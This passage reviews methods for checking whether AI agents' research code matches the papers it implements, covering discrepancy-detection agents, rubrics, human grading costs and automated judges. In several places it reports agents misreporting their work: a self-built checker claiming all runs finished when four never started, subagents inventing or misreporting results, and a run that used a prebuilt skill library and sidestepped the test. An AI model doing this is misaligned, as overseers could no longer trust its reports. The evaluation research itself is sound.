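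### Searching from the paper and from the code

Newer models and a better procedure have raised detection rates. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of several cooperating agents and tests it on the same real cases. A single GPT-5.4 agent detected 58.7% of them, more than the earlier models did. The full system, also running on GPT-5.4, detected 80.4%, with a precision of 93.7%.

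The system, called Dude, searches from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper. In the first search, one agent extracts individual claims about the algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data and training, and another finds the code behind each claim and decides whether it matches. In the second, one agent selects code components that look important, and another checks whether the paper describes them. The second search targets paper omissions, where Dude improved most over a single agent, by an average of 28.5 percentage points across four models.

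Each direction produces its own false alarms. Papers often describe a step in general terms, and an agent may assume one particular implementation and object when the code uses another valid one. Dude has a pair of agents review such cases for up to two rounds, with one rereading the paper for the exact description and the other rechecking the code. The search from the code risks reporting every piece of routine engineering as an omission, so a filter keeps only the components that matter to the particular paper. For instance, code that stores a model's numbers at lower precision is central to a paper on compressing models but trivial in a paper about a new classifier.

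In the ablations, a simpler multi-agent version that also searched in both directions detected 75.0% of the cases, but with only 74.2% precision. Removing the filter from Dude lowered its precision from 93.7% to 74.3% and raised recall by one point, so the filter discards a few real discrepancies along with many false ones. Dude used only 7% more tokens than the single agent.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues reused the known discrepancies from Baumgärtner and Gurevych instead of obtaining new expert labels, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide which reports matched them. Gemini had already helped validate those cases and had written one of the two reference descriptions of each. The team used their own expertise and Gemini 3.1 to label invalid and trivial reports as false positives, and left valid but previously unknown discrepancies out of the scores.

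Recall is probably the more reliable of the two results, because the discrepancies Dude had to find originally came from people's reports. The percentages correspond to 74 matches and five false positives across the whole dataset. Five is a small number to base a precision estimate on, and it depends on which unmatched reports the team and Gemini counted as valid. Dude also sorts claims into the same six categories that Baumgärtner and Gurevych used to describe their data, so it might score lower on an unrelated collection.

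The team also tested Dude and the single agent on 20 recent papers from two leading machine learning conferences. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and three invalid. This suggests that the improvement carries over to other papers. But the total number of discrepancies in the 20 papers is unknown, so recall can't be calculated.

### Errors that each approach leaves behind

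A drafted rubric repeats any misreading of the paper by the model that drafted it. If the paper's method rounds rewards down to a bin but the rubric calls for the nearest bin, the rubric will fail faithful code and pass unfaithful code. The same error affects every submission graded with that rubric, and judges who apply it carefully will all agree on the wrong verdict. The draft may also leave out a step of the method.

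Claude Fable 5, one of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, had a similar problem when it checked its own work. It had planned to evaluate four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then built its completion checker from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. An automated judge with an incomplete rubric can give the same false reassurance.

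A rubric based on the paper also has trouble with components the paper doesn't describe, unless whoever writes the rubric thinks to ask whether the code contains anything else that affects the result. Dude's search starts from the code, so it is better suited to these cases.

A direct search can miss discrepancies, so an empty report does not establish that a submission is free of them. Suppose 72.1% of submissions contain a discrepancy, the rate Fei and colleagues found, and each of these contains exactly one. If a search detects 80.4% of discrepancies and never raises a false alarm, about 34% of the submissions with an empty report will still contain one. With a detection rate of 46.7%, the figure is 58%. Both calculations assume that detection works as well on agents' code as on published papers, which nobody has established.

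A graded rubric records what the judge checked and passed. An expert can read it, notice that it omits the loss function, for example, and add an item. Dude produces a similar record when it extracts claims from the paper and marks each one as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found, but its final report leaves out the matched claims. Including them would show a reviewer which parts of the method the system had examined, although some of the matches could be wrong.

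The two approaches could also check each other. If a direct search finds a discrepancy that no rubric item covers, either the discrepancy is a false alarm or the rubric has a gap.

### The expert time that remains

When a model drafts the rubric, an expert still has to state what the method must do and review the draft. The only timing available here is from *DoGBench*, where rubrics averaged 10 or 11 criteria and took 30 to 60 minutes each, or about three to six minutes per criterion. At that rate, a PaperBench rubric of median size, with 192 leaves, would take roughly 9 to 18 hours, and its 90 or so code development leaves alone would take four to nine hours. Writing and refining a PaperBench rubric by hand took many tens of hours.

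The estimate is optimistic for research code because the maintainers already knew the software they were commenting on, while a reviewer who didn't invent the method must first read and understand the paper. Judging whether a criterion would reject a valid alternative implementation may also take longer than judging whether a page of documentation should mention a setting. Even so, a saving of half or more seems plausible, provided the expert doesn't simply approve the draft.

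A direct search needs no expert time before it runs, but someone has to check what it reports. Dude made 48 reports on the 20 recent papers, or 2.4 per paper, and GPT-5 averaged 4.6 per paper in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's tests. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, which is PaperBench's upper limit for a leaf, checking the reports on one submission would take about 35 to 70 minutes. Finding discrepancies the search missed would take much longer, because the expert would have to compare the paper and the code independently.

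Whether a reviewed rubric or direct search takes less work depends on how many submissions are graded with the same rubric. Nine hours of review come to about five minutes per submission if 100 agents attempt the same method, but remain nine hours if only one does. Direct search takes about the same amount of work for every submission. A carefully reviewed rubric can therefore be worthwhile for a benchmark, while a laboratory whose agents test a new method in every project would rarely reuse a rubric and has more reason to begin with a direct search.

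## Grading an implementation by hand: time, price and disagreement between experts

Once a rubric exists, someone has to apply it to each submission. In early trials for PaperBench, experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt at one paper. Starace and colleagues concluded that the benchmark would be impractical without automated grading.

### Checking one criterion

Starace and colleagues instruct their automated judge to grade in steps, and a human grader has to do much the same. The grader finds the passages in the paper relevant to the criterion and writes down what a correct implementation would look like. The grader then looks for the relevant files in the submission, compares them with that description, gives a 0 or a 1 and explains why. Writing the description first is sensible because tidy code can look right to someone who hasn't yet worked out what it should do.

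The encoder criterion in PaperBench requires code that rescales a reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down. Even if the grader finds a function that does exactly this, the program may never call it, so the grader has to follow the calls from the main script to the encoder. The script may also load a configuration file that changes the number of bins from 32 to 64.

The grader then has to trace the reward. Suppose the raw rewards range from −100 to 100, but an earlier step clips them to between −1 and 1. If the function still rescales by the raw range, every reward falls in bin 15 or bin 16, and the encoder receives almost no information, even though each line of code looks correct on its own. The written reason should therefore name the files and settings that the grader checked, so that someone else can repeat the check.

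Starace and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to establish that code is fully correct without running it. But the result of a run also needs interpretation. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, point out that a script can recreate a table from numbers saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. A run may fail because the code has an error, or only because the experiment needs more computing time than the reviewer has.

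Dong and colleagues had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 conference papers, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 called for no action from the authors, so a failed check was weak evidence of a fault. Three of the 48 successful checks called for a clarification or repair. Under PaperBench's stricter instructions, anything missing from the submission counts as a failure. This rule is easier to apply, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish a wrong method from an unfinished experiment.

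### Hours and price per submission

Starace and colleagues give two rough figures for grading a whole submission. They report "tens of hours" from their early trials, while their chart comparing human and automated graders assumes 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200. The figures don't quite agree, since "tens of hours" would normally mean at least 20. However, the chart covers attempts at only five papers, which may have been quicker to grade than usual.

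The table uses the size of the rubrics to calculate how long grading would take at two rates. The first is PaperBench's ceiling of 15 minutes per leaf. The second is about 1.7 minutes per leaf, the average pace needed to finish a rubric of mean size in 12 hours. None of the hours in the table were measured.

| Part of PaperBench | Leaves | Hours at 15 minutes per leaf | Hours at 1.7 minutes per leaf |
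|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rubric | 69 | 17 | 2 |
| Code development leaves in the median rubric | about 90 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Median rubric | 192 | 48 | 5.5 |
| Mean rubric | 416 | 104 | 12 |
| Largest rubric | 1,963 | 491 | 57 |

Many leaves take much less work than tracing a reward through an unfamiliar program, which nobody could do in 1.7 minutes. A grader who has found the training code for one dataset can quickly check the same requirement for the next. When a submission lacks an entire component, all the leaves for that component fail together. This must have happened often in PaperBench, where the best agent in the main test scored 21.0% and most scored below 10%. A submission without the required main script automatically fails every execution and result match leaf.

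Grading will probably take longer as agents improve, because a grader can dismiss missing code at a glance but has to read code that exists. The 15-minute ceiling applies to an expert who already knows the paper. Someone new to it would also need time to understand the method.

Starace and colleagues ran 646 attempts for their published results. Grading all of them by hand at 12 hours each would take 7,752 hours, or nearly four years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, and cost about $775,000. At 20 hours each, it would take almost six and a half years.

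Grading an attempt by hand would also cost about three times as much as producing it. A 12-hour attempt by an agent running o1 cost about $400 in model fees on average, while grading it would cost $1,200. Model prices have changed since 2025, but cheaper agents would widen the gap.

### Two papers and days of review

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran into the same shortage of expert time when they evaluated agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

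The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality, treated as a position in a space of traits, by changing the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have shifted. The authors wrote the question for the agent without suggesting an approach, and helped set a budget large enough to answer it.

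For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the team granted after the agents submitted drafts and rated them a "weak reject" in their own reviews. The team repaired a fault in the agent software and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

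The agents did all the engineering themselves, including managing rented processors, debugging their environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought its results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. When the team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and different agent software, it saw many of the same failures.

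These grades measure research quality, of which faithfulness is only one part. The authors scored quality, clarity, significance and originality, and objected mainly to the choice of data and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A perfectly faithful implementation of the same experiments would have received similar grades.

The project's own team did something closer to a faithfulness check. It reviewed all the code the agents had committed, along with the raw model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. It did find five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. But a search for deception can easily miss an honest mistake like the sigmoid in the earlier example.

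Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each needed an expert on the question and days of review. Two eight-hour days of review at PaperBench's assumed rate of $100 an hour would cost $1,600 per paper. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 in model credits, so the review may have cost more than the model calls, though not necessarily more than the total computing. The team also held back the papers from two pilot runs because it considered them too poor to be worth the authors' time.

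The graders had co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged the possible bias and released the reviews, but the people best qualified to judge a piece of research often have a stake in it.

### How far to trust one expert

Experts also disagree. NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Graders should agree more often on a leaf criterion, which is much narrower than a decision on a whole paper. But the modest agreement between evaluators in *ReplicatorBench* suggests that splitting the judgment into smaller parts doesn't eliminate disagreement.

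Starace and colleagues treat their human grades as the ground truth and give their human grader a perfect score on the cost chart. They don't report how often two experts would agree on a leaf's grade, so some of the errors attributed to automated judges could be the expert's.

Suppose a submission has 100 leaves, of which 20 are truly unmet, and the expert wrongly passes four of those 20. A perfect judge fails all 20, but only 16 of those failures match the expert's labels, so its measured precision on failures is 80%. A judge that makes the same four mistakes as the expert, and no others, scores 100%, so errors in the expert's labels can make a less accurate judge look better than a perfect one.

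A second expert would not necessarily expose such mistakes. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) studied this in a very different field in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, which examined how people and language models label schoolteachers' messages to an AI assistant. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages, choosing from 72 labels such as "unit planning" or "grading". Another education expert then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them.

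The study measures agreement as the number of labels that two coders share on a message, divided by the number that either of them used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did worse by the usual standard. But in the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's labels 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

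For some labels, the human coders agreed with each other fairly well, but the expert thought they were wrong. For example, they applied "entire lesson planning" too narrowly. In disputed cases, the expert endorsed 56% of the models' uses of this label and 32% of the humans'. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' different levels, the expert more often sided with the human coders, endorsing 86% of their disputed uses and 27% of the models'.

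The study relied on one expert, who had time for only 855 comparisons, and a typical label had only about 18 disputed cases. Another expert might have sided with the human coders. Liu and colleagues therefore show that higher agreement does not always mean higher quality, but they do not establish which side was right.

Faithfulness graders have firmer facts to work with, such as whether a program rounds a reward down. But they often have to interpret whether a departure from the paper matters to its claim, and graders who have trained together could share an interpretation that is too lenient or too strict.

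### What a second grader adds to the bill

The usual remedy is double grading with adjudication, in which two experts grade independently and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose each expert is wrong on 5% of leaves and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 9.5% of leaves (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 40 in a rubric of mean size. If the third expert takes 15 minutes on each, because disputed leaves are likely to be hard, adjudication adds ten hours to the 24 that the two graders spent. The total is 34 hours, or $3,400 per submission, compared with $1,200 for a single grading. Grading the 646 PaperBench runs this way would take nearly 22,000 hours.

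This makes grading much more accurate. If the third expert is also wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%. If a submission must pass every leaf, the chance that a flawless one graded on 40 leaves passes rises from 13% to 75%.

These figures assume that graders make errors independently. If both graders misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way, they agree and the third expert never sees the leaf. The method also needs three people who understand the paper, and for new research there may be only one. A cheaper option is to double-grade a random sample of the leaves, which gives an estimate of how often experts disagree but doesn't correct errors in the rest.

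### Whether AI assistance shortens expert review

An AI assistant could suggest faults or point the grader to the relevant code. The best evidence on whether this saves time comes from ordinary software review. In a controlled experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024), 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the implementation.

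Developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review written by GPT-4, and the rest with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers prepared these last reviews themselves but told the developers that the reviews were automated, to simulate an ideal assistant.

Neither GPT-4's review nor the ideal review saved developers time. Even with the ideal review, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. Developers who had GPT-4's review reported a larger number of minor issues than unaided reviewers, but not a larger number of serious ones. Assistance didn't make developers more confident in their reviews either.

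Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so the figure alone doesn't show that developers adopted its mistakes. There is clearer evidence that they overlooked issues it had missed. Unaided reviewers commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those given an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned. In faithfulness grading, an expert who uses an automated review could therefore miss the same discrepancies it does.

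The experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and programs of 75 to 528 lines that needed no specialist knowledge. Finding the relevant code takes little time in programs that short, but it may take most of the time in a large research repository, so a good assistant could help more there. The recorded reviews averaged at least 42 minutes for programs of about 250 lines. If code has about ten tokens per line, a repository of 39,000 tokens, the median in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's data, would take about 11 hours to review at that pace. This extrapolation is crude, but it makes PaperBench's 12 hours look reasonable.

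Some workplace studies are more favourable to AI assistance. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that GPT assistance cut the time taken to merge a proposed code change by more than 60%. But merge time includes waiting for reviewers and revising the code, so it can fall even if no one reads the code faster. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool at a company, developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, but most of those surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality.

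Whether the assistant presents its review first or only answers questions on demand may also matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared these two designs at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is not evidence of accuracy, and Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a review first narrows a reviewer's search.

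*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams that replicated published studies. The AI-led teams were much worse at finding coding and data errors, especially where a conceptual mistake led the code to handle data incorrectly. To address this, the paper's own system runs code and revises it until the output matches the published results. This catches errors that change the output, but it can also lead a model to the right number by the wrong method, as happened with the temperature column in the materials science example.

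In Dong and colleagues' conference audit, an agent did the checking and people approved every request before it went to an author. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20, though they could not always confirm full reproduction. Such approval protects authors from false alarms. Dong and colleagues mention a separate reproduction effort whose organisers had to withdraw a claim against a paper because the reproduction compared running times in different units. But reviewers who see only the problems an agent has raised cannot catch the ones it missed.

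A grader can guard against an assistant's influence by recording a verdict before reading the assistant's, but then the assistant saves no time on the first reading. The grader could instead use the assistant only to find the relevant passage and files. That seems fairly safe for a leaf that names a specific requirement, because the grader knows what to look for and can tell when the suggested file doesn't contain it. It is riskier for paper omissions, where the grader has to notice code that neither the paper nor the assistant has mentioned.

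## Automated judges: how they grade, what they cost and how often they match experts

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built an automated judge called SimpleJudge. In 2025 it cost about $66 to grade a submission, while they estimated that an expert would cost $1,200. Researchers have since built judges that can search a repository or run its code. All of these judges are much faster than a person, but their verdicts don't always match an expert's.

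### How SimpleJudge grades a leaf

SimpleJudge grades every leaf in the rubric separately, in five steps.

1. A filter keeps the submission's source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders such as installed libraries. For a result match leaf, it keeps documentation and any data files that changed after the main script started running.
2. If these files fit in the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge receives all of them. Otherwise it sees only their names, ranks them by relevance to the leaf and receives the top ten, or as many of those as fit.
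3. The prompt combines the files with the paper, both addenda, the items just before and above the leaf in the rubric, and the leaf itself. For execution and result match leaves, it also includes the log of the run.
4. The model writes down what a correct submission would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 0 or a 1 with reasons.
5. GPT-4o extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer.

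The ranking step is risky when grading faithfulness because the judge chooses files by name. For the encoder leaf, a file called "encoder" would rank near the top, but a configuration file that changes the number of bins from 32 to 64 might not make the top ten, and the judge can't retrieve it later. The judge could then pass the leaf because it saw a function that looks right.

The rule about data files prevents an agent from passing a result match leaf with a results file it wrote before the run. It doesn't help when the program writes out a stored answer, as in the quantum error-correction example, because the file's date will be recent.

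### What it cost and where it made mistakes

Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge on JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications started from scratch and others from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf to provide the labels.

| Judge model | Cost per submission | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match |
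|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

All five judges in the table are OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what a current model could do. The o1 judge cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini but scored only 0.01 higher, so the team used o3-mini for its main results. At $66 per run, grading all 646 published runs with o3-mini would cost about $43,000, compared with about $775,000 for grading by hand.

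Most of SimpleJudge's cost comes from resending the paper and the files with every call. It used about 50 million input tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 for each leaf in a rubric of average size. When it graded only the code development leaves, the cost was about $10 per submission.

That $10 is the relevant price for someone who mainly wants to know whether the code implements the method, but the judge's F1 on code development is 0.72, well below the headline figure of 0.83. Starace and colleagues claim only that 0.72 is acceptable for "tracking signal" on code development. Result match leaves are easier to grade, because the judge often only has to compare an output with a finding in the paper, or notice that there is no output.

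An F1 of 0.72 doesn't convert directly to an error rate, but if half the leaves are truly met and the judge wrongly passes as many as it wrongly fails, it gets 28% of them wrong, or about 25 of the 90 code development leaves in the median rubric. Errors this frequent make the judge unusable under the strict rule that every leaf must pass, since the chance of 40 correct verdicts in a row is about two in a million.

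The published results also don't include specificity. The same F1 could come from a lenient judge that passes much unfaithful code or from a strict one that rejects much faithful code.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleJudge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same submission. They did not test it on submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to future work.

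### Fewer verdicts for less money

In a preliminary experiment, Starace and colleagues made grading ten times cheaper by merging the lower levels of the rubric. The same reduction would cut the cost of grading a submission from $66 to about $7. Merging saves money because the model gives fewer verdicts, and it has to write out its reasoning for each one.

The experiment compared only overall scores, which can agree by accident. In the small rubric for the sigmoid network, the correct scores are 1/3 for the layer and 1 for the experiment, which give 0.6 overall. A judge that gave the layer 2/3 and the experiment 1/2 would also reach 0.6, despite being too lenient about the method and too strict about the experiment.

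Merging may therefore be good enough for tracking an agent's average progress, but using it to check faithfulness would first require comparing its results with expert labels on the parts of the method that matter.

### Judges that search the repository

A judge with tools can open whichever files it needs, and some can also run the code. Running the code should help reveal faults that are hard to find by reading it. In the earlier example where clipping put every reward in bin 15 or 16, each line of the encoder looked correct. A judge that ran a range of rewards through the program and printed the bins would detect the problem immediately, but it might not run that test.

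Starace and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges that act as agents were more accurate than ordinary ones on certain tasks. None of the three projects described next compared the two kinds of judge on the same submissions, so they don't settle whether that holds for research code.

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that searches code without running it. The benchmark draws 1,491 claims from 30 machine learning papers, each about a detail of the paper's method, such as a threshold, a formula or the order of two training stages. Models drafted the claims and people reviewed them, rejecting about 17%. The judge, GPT-5.5, looked for the code behind each claim and scored the match on five levels, from 0 for absent or contradictory code to 1 for a faithful implementation. Across 12 combinations of model and agent software, the average score was 0.221.

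To test the judge, people checked a random sample of 200 scores against the evidence and agreed with about 87% of them. Most of the 26 or so disagreements were about methods and formulas. The difficult choice was between a score of 0.5, for a core mechanism that is present but incomplete, and 0.25, for one the agent replaced with something else.

That boundary matters for faithfulness. Method and formula claims make up about a third of the benchmark, so a proportional sample of 200 would contain about 67. If 20 of the disagreements were among those 67, agreement on method claims would be about 70%. The 20 is a guess, since Hu and colleagues don't give the exact number, but the overall 87% probably overstates agreement on the claims that matter most.

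The people checking the judge's work could see its scores, so they may have overlooked what the judge missed, like the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

Huang and colleagues took more care over this with AutoMat, their benchmark of 85 claims from computational materials science. They chose 40 runs to cover different agents and kinds of task, and experts scored them without seeing the judge's assessment or the agent's own conclusions. The judge could explore all the files from a run and had an expert's step-by-step instructions for reproducing the claim, which the agents never saw.

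The weighted kappa of 0.69 came from scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and the judge was within one point of the experts for 80% of the runs. In the other eight runs, they differed by at least two points, the gap between "mostly reproduced" and "mostly failed". The judge was slightly stricter than the experts overall. It agreed with them only moderately about why runs had failed, so Huang and colleagues use its diagnoses for rough totals but not to explain individual runs.

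The expert's instructions probably helped the judge a lot. New research has no such instructions unless someone writes them, so the same judge might agree with experts less often there.

### A judge that can rerun the experiment

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, published in August 2026, gave the judge even more freedom and compared it with paid experts. Researchers at the company Inherent built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to run an experiment that reproduces the figure. The agent has one hour and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor, so it often has to design a smaller version of the original experiment.

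Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task from a short set of general instructions. It doesn't see the missing figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim and not on details such as axis range. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to judge a run. It can inspect the agent's files and full action history, compare the result with the original figure and rerun the code.

The judge averages its scores on the rubric's five dimensions, only one of which covers the implementation. A run with a completely wrong implementation and full marks on the other four would therefore score 0.8 out of 1, although a wrong method would probably lower its other scores too.

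Inherent used these scores to train its own agent, Faraday, so Faraday could have learned any systematic mistakes the judge made. A judge might also favour code from its own model, and GPT-5.5 both writes code for Faraday and was one of the agents Faraday competed against. *ReplicatorBench* raises the same concern and compares scores from GPT-4o, its main judge, with scores from GPT-5.

Inherent recruited 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for them and paid each £150 per task, plus bonuses. They produced 117 rankings, which cost at least £17,550. They saw the code, the history of each run and the original figure, but not which agent had done the work. Inherent told them to follow their own judgment of what a faithful replication should look like.

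Of these rankings, 76 came from a study of whether task-specific rubrics helped. The researchers compared the judge with a second one that used the same model and one general prompt for every task. They selected ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly, and 19 people each ranked six runs per task. The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's tau. Six runs form 15 pairs, and without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2.

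| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| General judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the general judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The rubric judge ordered 60% of pairs the way a person did, compared with 50% expected by chance. This rate is low partly because of the choice of tasks. When two judges disagree about a pair, a person can agree with only one of them, so the judges' rates of agreement with people on such pairs must add up to 100%. Tasks with many disputed pairs therefore pull both rates towards 50%. Choosing such tasks is a sensible way to find out which judge is better, but the resulting agreement score of 0.19 is probably lower than the rubric judge would get on ordinary tasks.

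The study also didn't establish which judge is better. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of disputed pairs, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.109). The study's heading for these results, "Rubric judge reliably captures human taste", is stronger than the evidence supports. But two people agreed on only 65% of pairs, so the judge had little room to do better on these tasks.

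The remaining 41 rankings came from 11 people and covered only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of the 41 (71%), whereas random ranking would put it first in a third of cases. They preferred it to Claude in 80% of cases and to GPT-5.5 in 88%. A large gap in the judge's scores therefore helps predict people's preferences, although in 12 cases they thought at least one other run was as good or better.

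Some of the large gaps do reflect differences in faithfulness. One task came from a paper about an agent that learns skills in a crafting game and reuses them later. The best Claude run started with a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over to new tasks. Faraday ran a separate learning phase first, as the experiment required.

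The researchers say the selected cases can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. They also didn't collect rankings for runs that the judge had placed far below the others, so the study can't show how often the judge harshly marks down good work.

### Why the results don't form a league table

| Benchmark | What the judge does | Sample compared with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Passes or fails each leaf | All leaves for replications of five papers | F1 of 0.83, and 0.72 on code development |
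| Replica, disputed tasks | Ranks six runs | 76 rankings on ten tasks | Kendall's tau of 0.19 |
| Replica, large gaps | Puts Faraday clearly first of three | 41 rankings | People agreed in 29 (71%) |
| SA-Bench | Scores a claim on five levels | 200 random scores | People confirmed about 87% |
| AutoMat | Scores a run from 1 to 5 | 40 runs | Weighted kappa of 0.69, with 80% within one point |

The measures can give very different numbers for the same verdicts, so these figures don't establish that the SA-Bench judge is the best and the Replica judge the worst. Suppose an expert gives four runs scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives each of them one point less. The judge ranks the runs in the same order as the expert, so tau is 1. All its scores are within one point of the expert's, but none is identical, so exact agreement is 0%. Weighted kappa, which penalises gaps by their square, is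 0.71. If success means a score of at least 4, as in AutoMat, the judge and the expert agree on three of the four runs.

The samples differ as much as the measures do. Inherent picked disputed tasks, while Hu and colleagues sampled at random from scores that included many easy cases. About 39% of all SA-Bench scores were zeros, including some for code that contained only a placeholder. The human graders' tasks also differed, since AutoMat's experts scored runs from scratch and SA-Bench's reviewers checked existing scores.

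Among these results, the 0.72 from PaperBench comes closest to measuring whether a judge can recognise a faithful implementation. It is also the oldest, and its models are now far out of date. The newer studies used better judges but covered broader questions or, in SA-Bench's case, tested the judge less strictly. Running a current model on JudgeEval, which is public, would be a cheap first step towards updating the PaperBench figure.

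### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Two runs of the Replica judge agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with a person. This consistency is useful, especially for training, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate. For example, a judge that always mistakes the sigmoid for a routine detail will wrongly pass the layer on every run.

Averaging several runs doesn't solve this. If a judge's score is the correct score plus a fixed error and a random one, averaging m independent runs divides the variance of the random error by m but leaves the fixed error unchanged. Inherent averaged three runs of the rubric judge during training and found that matching that noise level with the general judge would have taken eight. The rubric judge therefore saved computing, but this comparison doesn't measure the fixed error.

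*SWE Atlas* gives another example, from ordinary software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times, with an average kappa of 0.983 between its own verdicts. But three newer judges from different developers, grading a common set of responses, reached kappas of only 0.74 to 0.84. When two judges disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, one of them must be wrong, even if each grades consistently.

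Repeated tests with the same model, task format and prompt also can't show how much a judge's decisions depend on those choices. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work on automated judges of code and concludes that their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt design.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two automated judges each score 300 answers three times, and nine people rate the answers to provide a reference. Comparing a judge's repeated scores shows how consistent it is, and comparing them with the human ratings shows how accurate it is. The repeated scores cost very little, but the human ratings require the expert time that a judge is supposed to save, so a developer might report only the first comparison.

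### Judges that went beyond their tests

Even a tested judge may grade work that the test didn't cover. JudgeEval includes only four of PaperBench's 20 papers, so SimpleJudge's grades on the other 16 were not compared with human grades. Its accuracy may well be similar there, but the papers range from language models to differential equations and their rubrics vary widely in size. The gap in testing was larger for Lee and colleagues' judge, whose verdicts on mismatches between paper and code were almost untested.

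Hu and colleagues relied on a weaker judge, GPT-4o, when they designed SA-Bench. In a pilot study, it marked 312 leaves across five papers as failed, and the researchers sorted its explanations into the four types of mismatch that the benchmark now uses. Some of those verdicts were probably mistakes, because GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.68 on code development leaves in JudgeEval. Such mistakes may not matter much for a list of types, but they would matter if someone used the same verdicts to estimate how common each type is. The team later sorted 7,034 zero scores from GPT-5.5 by searching for keywords in its explanations, which adds another possible source of error.

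Inherent discloses two uses of its judge that it never checked with people. In one, Faraday and Claude attempted eight experiments at full scale, with up to eight hours and eight processors each, and the judge preferred Faraday on five. These runs could be much longer and more complicated than the one-hour runs that people had ranked.

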